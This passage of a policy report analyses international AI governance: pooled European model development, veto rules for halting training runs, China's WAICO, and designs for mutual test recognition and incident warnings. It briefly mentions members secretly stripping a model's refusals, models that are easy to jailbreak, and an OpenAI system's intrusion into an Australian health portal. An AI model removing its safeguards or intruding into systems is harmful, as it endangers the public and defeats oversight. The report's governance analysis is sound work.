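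Airbus is a more encouraging precedent politically than technologically. An airline can fly the same aircraft for decades, while a frontier model can lose its lead within months. Brookings also notes that Airbus had a balance sheet, responsibility for delivery and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, Europe's attempt at a shared cloud, had none of these and never produced a rival to the American companies.

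### Apertus and its hosts

Switzerland's Apertus is the best existing example of a public base model. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* explains that the developers trained the model on more than 1,000 languages and that anyone can inspect its training data, code and weights. This openness would help members who distrust each other, because they could check what went into the model. IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reports that the latest version also handles images and sound, and can be used to build AI agents.

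Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year and was put to real use, but that weaknesses on key tasks make it less competitive. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, one-fortieth as many as Kimi K3.

Most people lack the hardware to run Apertus, so a nonprofit, the Public AI Inference Utility, offers it free on the web. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* lists the hosts whose computers may answer a user's question, including the Swiss supercomputing centre, AI Singapore, Australia's national computing facility and companies in Austria and Norway. If one host drops out, the others can presumably carry on. However, the hosts share the cost of running the model, which is where pooling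 saves least, and Switzerland trained it alone. Amazon, which must obey American law, is also a host.

Ibrahim reports that Singapore's SEA-LION has adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages. Switzerland pre-trained the model and Singapore adapted it, without a treaty or a joint company. But Singapore has no formal say in what the Swiss train next. Its neighbours have much the same problem with SEA-LION, because Singapore alone paid for it. Tan and colleagues place SEA-LION among public projects that produce research but struggle to turn it into products.

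### Who would own the model

The four plans for joint development give different answers about contributions and rights.

| | Abecassis and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Leicht | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Bridge powers, without a list | Ten named countries and others | The EU, Canada and Australia first | Seven EU states, open to others |
| Money | Members' funding, with rights to match | Governments and private investors | About $500 billion, mostly from treasuries | Over €1 billion, partly in computing time |
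| Staff | Leading researchers called home from abroad | Existing national laboratories and companies | About 3,000, many from American laboratories | Researchers hired by the laboratory |
| Rights to the model | Founders decide, probably licences | Each country's company or laboratory owns its adapted version | A company that the governments own | Undecided |

The EFAI column draws on Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, which explains that a public consortium of states will own the nonprofit laboratory. The laboratory will choose the projects and divide the computing time. The founders want both open science and new companies, but have not decided how to license models or their weights.

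Licences that let each member keep a copy of the model's weights increase the risk of theft. Suppose seven members each hold a copy, and each copy has an independent 2 percent chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that at least one is stolen is 13 percent. Keeping only one copy would hold the risk at 2 percent, but the host government could then seize the model or cut off the other members. As a compromise, the members could encrypt the stored weights and divide the key so that, for example, any four of them could unlock the weights together. This protects the model in storage, though whoever runs the computers might still copy it once it is in use.

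Members can also contribute data without handing it over. In federated training, each country trains the model on its own computers and sends the others only the resulting changes to the weights. Abecassis and colleagues cite a French collaboration with the University of Bristol as evidence that this works. They concede that concentrated computing still has some advantage, and the collaboration's success at its scale does not show that the method would work for a frontier model.

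### One base model, several sets of values

Members with different politics could share pre-training and do their own post-training. France and Japan, for example, could each decide how their version discusses history or religion. Pre-training text also influences a model's values, so members would have to agree on the mix of languages and sources, and publish it so that each could see what its version was trained on.

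Some rules would have to be the same for all members. Every version of the model should refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction, and members should retest each version after local training, since Chae and colleagues found that some adapted models were less safe than their base models. A member that holds the weights can still secretly remove the refusals. If the model is dangerous without them, the consortium should run it centrally and let members customise it through a service, even though they would lose some sovereignty.

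### Who could stop a training run

All four plans leave this open. Brookings suggests requiring a supermajority for major decisions about shared resources, so that no single member can dominate or block them. This rule works well for spending decisions but is poorly suited to stopping a dangerous training run.

Suppose a consortium has nine members. Each has an independent 70 percent chance of recognising a dangerous training run and a 10 percent chance of wrongly wanting to stop a safe one.

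| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 61% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 5% |
| 4 | 97% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 73% | Under 0.1% |

More than a quarter of dangerous runs go ahead if it takes six votes to stop one. Far fewer do if it takes six votes to continue, because any four members can then stop a run. These figures are optimistic, since real members would read the same test reports and often make the same mistakes. Still, the consortium should require a vote to continue whenever a model passes an agreed danger threshold.

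The formal voting rule may matter less than where the computers are. A government that hosts a core site can cut its power regardless of the vote, while a member without one can only object. Spreading a training run over three countries therefore gives each host a veto in practice, and it also gives Washington three governments to pressure.

### Too slow and too small

Leicht set out in June 2026 what a serious attempt would cost. He arrived at roughly $500 billion over four years:

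- $275–300 billion for chips and data centres
- $80 billion to keep voters and industries on side, for example with electricity subsidies
- $65 billion for staff, including packages in the hundreds of millions for each founder
- $25 billion to rent computers until the new ones are ready
- $25 billion to buy the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere
- $13 billion for energy and electricity grids
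- $3 billion for foreign AI agents to write code.

Abecassis and colleagues project much lower costs. Their figures for the leading computing cluster in each year from 2026 to 2028 add up to $37 billion, about an eighth of Leicht's figure for chips and data centres. They extrapolate from past trends and warn that the method is unreliable. Leicht also includes the computing power for experiments and for AI agents that help with research, which can far exceed what the final training run uses. Anthropic's rent suggests that Leicht's estimate is more accurate.

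US opposition may be harder to overcome than the cost. Leicht expects the United States to tempt individual members away with data centres or exemptions from export controls, and it could also refuse to sell the chips. He proposes threatening to withhold European chipmaking machines in response, but admits this is a very risky bet. He thinks the project would need about two years to deploy a frontier model even if all goes well, and he does not expect governments to try.

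Leicht also rejects a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that such a project would not help if America withheld its best models, and that importing those models would be cheaper if America did not.

This leaves out what happened in June, when American controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. A slightly weaker European model could have kept many hospitals and ministries running until the controls ended. A fallback is worth having when access is unreliable, even if it would not survive a permanent cut-off. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that a failed attempt would still leave members with trained staff, data and better infrastructure, although they concede that only a frontier-level model would end members' dependency.

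Brookings proposes focusing instead on AI for robots, electricity grids, hospitals and ports, where buyers care who controls the system. Governments could commit part of their existing purchasing to these systems. EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year, 200 times the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Tarkowski and Sieker's *European Public AI Policy Brief* also calls for public investment to start from identified needs. Systems like these are a better use of a few billion euros than a frontier model too small to compete.

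### One more competitor in the race

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding another serious competitor usually makes disaster more likely. Supporters of joint development can reply that it reduces the number of developers, but whether it does depends on what the members would have built on their own.

Suppose twenty weak national projects each carry a 0.01 percent risk of catastrophe, for a total of 0.2 percent. If they merge into one frontier developer with a risk of 1 percent, the total rises fivefold. But if five of them would otherwise have reached the frontier separately, at 1 percent each, the total would have been 4.9 percent, so merging reduces the risk.

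The first case looks closer to the truth. Supporters want to pool resources because they think no middle power can reach the frontier alone. If they are right, a successful project would replace mostly harmless models with a potentially dangerous one. A government would also find it hard to reconcile membership in the project with the coalition's aim of deterring superintelligence.

A joint developer would let its members regulate models at the point of creation, which, as Schwab and colleagues point out, a government that hosts no frontier developer cannot do. It would also give members a place in any talks about slowing AI development. More parties would make those talks harder, unless the members agreed beforehand to match any verified limit that American and Chinese developers accepted.

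An American-led project for allies would avoid creating a separate rival. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that such a partnership could be safer and less prone to misuse than projects led by large companies or individual states, and that access to chips would give allies a reason to join. After June, however, many middle powers would hesitate to rely on American leadership.

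### The spread of dangerous capabilities

A joint project would also teach more people how to build dangerous models. Leicht's plan depends on hiring staff from American laboratories, partly for the secrets they bring, a practice he compares to "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Those staff would later take what they knew to other employers and countries.

Abecassis and colleagues see one source of this risk as a benefit. They argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a technology from others. That is welcome when the technology is a medical model, but members could also struggle to withhold a model that can help make a pathogen. Taylor and Tan's proposal has a similar problem, because the joint laboratory would give away its base models.

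Releasing a model openly is much easier to defend when it is well behind the frontier. Many ministries already build on Qwen or Mistral's models, whose developers have published no dangerous-capability tests. A jointly funded successor to Apertus, with published tests and a team that issues fixes, could give these ministries a safer model to build on without adding a frontier competitor. However, any flaw in it would affect all of them.

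Joint projects therefore face a trade-off between safety and sovereignty. The safest project is a modest one, but it would do little to end dependence on American frontier models. A project ambitious enough to end that dependence would need secure model weights, compulsory tests and a rule allowing a minority of members to stop a training run. EFAI's founders have chosen a modest budget and still have to write the licences. Before the laboratory opens, they could add rules for testing models and stopping training runs, since no member yet has a model to lose.

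## How the international institutions could fit together

The founders of a joint laboratory can write its safety rules themselves. To influence developers elsewhere, a government needs an institution that includes those developers' governments. Several such institutions exist, but those that include both the United States and China provide little more than a forum for discussion.

### What decides which developers a body can reach

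An international organisation has no direct authority over Anthropic or Alibaba. It can reach a developer only through a member state that can give the developer orders, so its membership limits what it can do. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, five are American, three are Chinese and one is French. An organisation missing either the United States or China will therefore miss at least three of them, even if every other country joins.

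The location of an international body's seat matters because the host country can interfere. International organisations usually have legal immunity, but given China's data laws, an American developer would still hesitate to send an unreleased model to an office in Shanghai. A seat in Washington would be little better, because an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could bar the body's foreign testers from American models.

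If decisions have to be unanimous, a developer's home state can veto any rule it dislikes. If a majority is enough, countries with no advanced developers can adopt rules that the countries with such developers then ignore. Weighted votes are a compromise. ITER, the international project to build a fusion reactor, gives the EU 45 percent of the votes and other members about 10 percent each, but still requires unanimity on many issues, according to *Lit review of some international organisations*. The United States, China, Russia and India all belong to ITER, so rivals can share an expensive technical project, though it probably helps that none of them expects a fusion reactor to provide a decisive military advantage.

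Funding gives the largest contributors influence that may not appear in the voting rules. The mandate also matters, because a body limited to civilian AI cannot ask about a training run that an army has taken over.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI organisation and a thirteen-point plan for AI governance (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, dates the proposal for the organisation to 26 July and presents it as a response to developing countries that want to close the digital divide.

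Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July.

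*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists all 37 members. Besides China, they include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Serbia. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's population. On rough current figures, the share is about 40 percent, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

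Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. It limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it these functions:

- matching members that need AI products with members that can supply them
- helping members build up their AI skills and capacity
- aligning national strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- scientific cooperation, including work on open-source AI
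- promoting global governance in step with the UN, and working with other organisations.

One of WAICO's stated purposes is to address the risks of AI, but none of its listed functions specifically covers testing models, inspecting developers or warning of incidents. Members could include safety tests under "technical standards".

A Council of all members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 37 signatories joined, 25 would make a quorum, and 17 votes could then carry a decision. China could therefore formally lose a vote about its own developers, although few members would want to outvote the host that trains their officials.

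The agreement takes effect after only three states have ratified it. Magliveras worries that a single vote could settle a matter in a three-member WAICO. It would actually take two votes, because two members would make a quorum and both would have to agree. Even so, two governments could make decisions for a world organisation.

In August, WAICO had not yet announced its leadership, and the chair's powers depended on rules not yet adopted. The Council still had to set members' contributions, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. Any state may apply to join, and the Council can admit non-members as observers, so the United States or the EU could attend meetings without joining. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports, from a private conversation with a Chinese official, that Beijing wants many more members, mostly from the Global South.

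### What supporters and critics expect from WAICO

Supporters see WAICO as a way to give countries that had no say in AI governance a role in it. Guterres said at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, the telecommunications body of several former Soviet states, similarly argues that rules should also suit countries still building their digital capacity.

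There are also modest practical benefits. China has promised 5,000 training places over five years, according to *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative* (Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, 2026). If these were shared equally among the other 36 signatories alone, each would get about 28 a year.

Critics suspect that the rules will be Chinese. Chatham House interprets "human control", one of Xi Jinping's principles for AI, as control by Communist Party bodies such as China's internet regulator. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO can spread Chinese norms without replacing other institutions. It can gradually change what governments consider normal by training officials and setting technical standards, and its members can then argue for the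 same approach elsewhere. The signatories hold 37 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, which is well short of a majority but enough to make their support worth seeking.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, doubts that WAICO is mainly about norms. She thinks it looks like a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through Chinese models than through documents. If so, WAICO's influence depends on China continuing to give good models away. China could stop, because Chinese agencies have discussed restricting foreign downloads and because open models earn their developers very little, as the economist Alicia García Herrero points out in the same CEIAS collection.

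Blablová's reading fits the agreement best so far, because most of the listed functions concern trade, training and technology. Caster describes what WAICO might become, and he calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective for now.

### The UN, the summits and the clubs of rich countries

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two bodies on civilian AI. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity and are supposed to summarise the evidence every year without telling governments what to do. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments can discuss the Panel's findings.

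At the Dialogue's first session in July 2026, Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap open models as a public good, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters. Magliveras finds that the UN has done little of substance on AI regulation and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. This is a fair description of the Dialogue but a harsh judgment of a scientific panel, which isn't supposed to regulate anything.

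The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. Switzerland is due to host the next one in 2027. The summits have produced voluntary declarations, and the most useful result is probably the Seoul commitments, which developers themselves signed. Each host sets its own agenda, and the emphasis has moved from safety towards economic development. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, but the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi one, which committed them to less on safety.

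The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The G7's Hiroshima process added a voluntary code of conduct for developers, and since 2025 the OECD has collected companies' reports on how they follow it. The OECD also tracks AI incidents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) uses its data to show a rise from about 400 incidents in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. But the tracker relies on news stories, so the rise partly reflects how much journalists write about AI. The tracker would also have missed OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian health portal until somebody made it public.

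### Who belongs to what

The testing network described earlier consists of nine states and the EU. Only Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO, and no EU country has signed the WAICO agreement. Kenya could share the network's testing guidance with WAICO, but Kenya has no binding rules on AI testing and played only a small role in the network's joint exercises.

| Body | Members | Companies in the index with a home state inside | Most it can do at present |
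|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 37 signatories | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Train officials, align standards |
| Testing network | Nine states and the EU | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral | Run joint tests, publish guidance |
| G7 and OECD | Mostly rich democracies | The same six | Agree principles, collect reports |
| UN Dialogue | All UN members | All nine | Discuss |
| AI summits | Those the host invites | All nine | Issue voluntary declarations |

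Several countries with notable developers are in neither WAICO nor the testing network. India and the United Arab Emirates are the most important, followed by Saudi Arabia, which funds ALLaM, and Switzerland, which built Apertus. Chile and Thailand are also outside both. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* notes that India belongs to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain agreement. However, that agreement covers chips and minerals.

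Taiwan would be harder to include because China would block its membership of any UN body. Taiwan developed the TAIDE language model and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a "universal" organisation would exclude a central part of the supply chain.

### One universal agency

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, posted in July 2025 but written the previous September, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes four institutions. The last is the joint Western laboratory mentioned in the section on shared development. The other three fit together as follows:

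1. Each government regulates its own largest training runs. Developers first have to give notice, then provide a risk assessment, and eventually obtain approval before they start training or release a model.
2. An International AI Agency grows out of the testing network and the summits. It runs tests, sets common safeguards, monitors whether countries keep to them and finally tries out inspections of data centres. It also shares the benefits of AI.
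3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries may import advanced chips only if the agency has certified their regulations.

The third step gives this plan an enforcement mechanism, which most proposals lack. Belfield argues for it on the grounds that AI depends on very few suppliers. Many steps in making advanced chips are done by only one to three companies, while each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

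The threat to withhold chips is weakest against China, which already can't buy the best American ones. Belfield's agency could offer to restore access, but after the November 2026 chip rule it is hard to imagine the US government agreeing. The plan also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous, visible data centres, so that regulators can concentrate on five to ten companies. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if developers could spread training over many sites or achieve the same results with much less computing. President Trump has already revoked one of the plan's starting points, the 2023 executive order that required American developers to report large training runs.

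Zeng and colleagues would put the UN at the centre instead. Their report, published by China's World Internet Conference in November 2025, draws lessons from four existing systems: nuclear safety for inspections combined with technical help, climate change for regular scientific assessments, trade for binding dispute settlement, and public health for compulsory outbreak reporting. A Cambridge researcher co-led the project and foreign experts contributed, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions. The participants included Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax but no American AI developer.

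Belfield's plan starts with American allies and relies on control of chips to bring in everyone else, while Zeng and colleagues start with every country and rely on consent. Their plan is more attractive to governments that fear American control, but the World Trade Organization shows how fragile consent can be. Its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A state that loses the first stage of a case can now often block the ruling by appealing, because nobody can hear the appeal. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so an AI tribunal would probably fare no better while he is president.

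### Rival groups that recognise each other's tests

The second design assumes that there will be a Western group and a Chinese-led one, and would connect them. Each group would test its own developers' models by an agreed method, and the other would accept the results. A European regulator could then admit a Chinese model based on a Chinese test report, without repeating the tests. A Caixin Global (2026) summary, labelled as AI-generated, reports that Guterres called for mutually recognised standards on testing, risk identification and liability.

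Something similar already works for chemicals. Since 1981, countries in an OECD system have accepted each other's safety data if it comes from laboratories that follow common rules and are checked by national inspectors. India, Brazil, Malaysia and South Africa take part without being OECD members, and the last three have signed up to WAICO. The system has lasted largely because it saves companies money.

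But a government might gain much more by hiding what an AI model can do than by lying about a new paint, so the groups would need to recheck some of each other's results. Suppose one group reports on 40 models in a year and 4 of the reports are false. If a retest always exposes a false report, the other group has a 43 percent chance of catching at least one by retesting 5 models at random, and a 70 percent chance by retesting 10.

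Anyone can retest an open-weight model without permission, but retesting a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. In practice, the West could therefore check China's models, more of which are open-weight, more easily than China could check the West's. Chinese negotiators would notice this. Each side also has little for the other to recognise yet, because WAICO has no testing programme and the Western network's guidance covers only the simpler kinds of test.

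### A division of labour

A third approach gives each task to whichever body can already do something like it. The UN Panel would assess the science, the American and Chinese governments would warn each other of incidents, and the testing institutes would handle testing. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), based on 714 documents from international organisations, favours cooperation on specific subjects because countries can do this without first agreeing on broad principles.

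The difficulty is passing information between the bodies. Suppose that Singapore's institute finds that a popular Chinese open-weight model gives serious help with making a pathogen:

1. The institute tells the developer and the Chinese government privately.
2. China confirms the finding and warns other governments that use the model.
3. Those governments tell hospitals, ministries and hosting sites to stop using or distributing it, or to install a fix.
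4. The UN Panel later describes the general type of danger in its annual report, without the details that would help someone repeat it.

No institution currently handles step 2, because the US-China channel connects only two capitals. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which Zeng and colleagues cite, would be a good model. It requires a state that has a nuclear accident to warn any country the accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. An AI version could be equally short. It would need a UN office to pass on messages but no inspectors, and it could cover India, the Gulf states and Australia.

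The table compares the three designs. The ratings are rough judgements.

| | Universal agency | Two groups with mutual recognition | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Nearly complete, if both powers join | Most leading developers, but not India or the Gulf unless they choose a group | Complete for science, patchy for tests and warnings |
| Speed | Slow | Moderate | Fast, since most parts exist at least on paper |
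| Enforceability | High if the agency controls access to chips, otherwise low | Moderate, since a group can refuse to recognise bad tests | Low, and dependent on national law |
| Tolerance of different political systems | Low if members must regulate alike, higher with a narrow mandate | High | High |

The International Atomic Energy Agency's founding treaty entered into force more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not enter into force until 1970. WAICO went from proposal to signature in under a year, but it places very few obligations on its members.

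The division of labour is the best choice for the next few years. Its weak enforcement matters less while inspectors cannot yet verify most of what a stronger agency would enforce. It also allows governments to adopt the other designs later. If the institutes develop tests that China trusts, the two groups can begin to recognise each other's results, and an agency could eventually take over the system. If enforcement has to come soon because the danger is closer than governments think, the division of labour is the wrong choice, and something like Belfield's chip agreement would be worth a much larger political fight.

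### Does including authoritarian states legitimise them?

Caster complains that Serbia, a European state, lent early legitimacy to an organisation designed to make state control of information look normal. Human rights groups could make the same complaint if the testing network admitted China.

How much this matters depends on the body's mandate. International health rules require dictatorships and democracies alike to report outbreaks, and hardly anyone takes this as approval of the dictatorships' censorship. Jointly testing whether a model helps make nerve gas shouldn't imply approval either. The complaint is much stronger against a body that aligns "governance rules" in general, as WAICO may do, because those rules could include how to make a chatbot avoid the subject of Tiananmen.

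However, even a narrow body can give its members prestige. A government could advertise its membership at home or use technical meetings to promote its surveillance products. Other members can limit this by publishing each country's test results by name and keeping political content out of the tests. They could also let independent researchers and human rights groups attend. China might refuse to join on these terms, and the other members would then have to decide whether having observers matters more to them than having China as a member.

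### Does excluding them leave the riskiest gaps?

The opposite objection is that a safety body without authoritarian states leaves out the most dangerous developers. This is largely true of China. None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a risk framework, and national projects in six countries build on Chinese models. Blablová adds that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. Strict rules for everyone else achieve little when a single unsafe model is enough to cause the harm, as with help with biological weapons.

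The testing network doesn't need China's permission to test Qwen or Kimi K3, because anyone can download them. But excluding China deprives the network of access to models before their release, early warning of problems in Chinese laboratories, and a government that can order developers to fix them. These benefits would be valuable, but only if China actually provided them. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and then didn't publish the safety framework it had promised, so participation doesn't guarantee that a developer will keep its commitments.

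The charge is much weaker for most other authoritarian states. Belarus and Nicaragua have no developer near the frontier, so leaving them out of a testing exercise barely raises the risk of an accident. Including them in the warning system matters more, because an AI agent could break into a network in any country and criminals can misuse a downloaded model anywhere. A sensible rule is therefore to admit every state to the warning system and invite states to the testing work according to what their developers can build. That rule would bring China, the Emirates and India into the testing work, whatever anyone thinks of their governments.

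Excluding countries also encourages them to build their own institutions. SESEC interprets WAICO as the result of a long Chinese effort to shape an alternative system instead of accepting existing rules. China might have founded WAICO anyway to gain influence, but Washington's talk of using the testing network to counter authoritarian influence has probably made it easier for China to recruit members.

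### What developers should and should not do

Developers know the most about their models, so an institution that kept them out would write bad tests. They should supply technical information, report incidents, give testers access and help design testing methods. Companies already do comparable work at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, where they can join technical study groups but have no vote on treaties.

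Governments, not AI developers, should decide how much danger is acceptable. A developer that helps set the threshold for stopping a training run has billions at stake in the decision, and a large company may also favour rules that a smaller rival can't afford to follow. Governments should publish the advice they receive from each company.

Money is another way to gain influence. WAICO may accept contributions from corporations if its Council agrees and the money does not distort its purposes. Alibaba could in principle help fund an organisation that sets standards for Alibaba's models. The West has a similar problem, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers. It would be better if every large developer paid a compulsory fee into a common fund, and the institutes chose the testers and paid them from it. The fee could depend on computing power or revenue, so a small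 team adapting a language model would pay nothing.

Giving companies a seat does not include movements that have no legal organisation. The sites that host their models could represent them in technical discussions, although hosting companies have their own interests, and one of them, Hugging Face, now belongs to Nvidia. The movements should also be able to comment publicly on draft tests, as anyone can on many draft technical standards. Some of their members know a lot about removing safeguards, and it is better to hear from them before a test becomes official.
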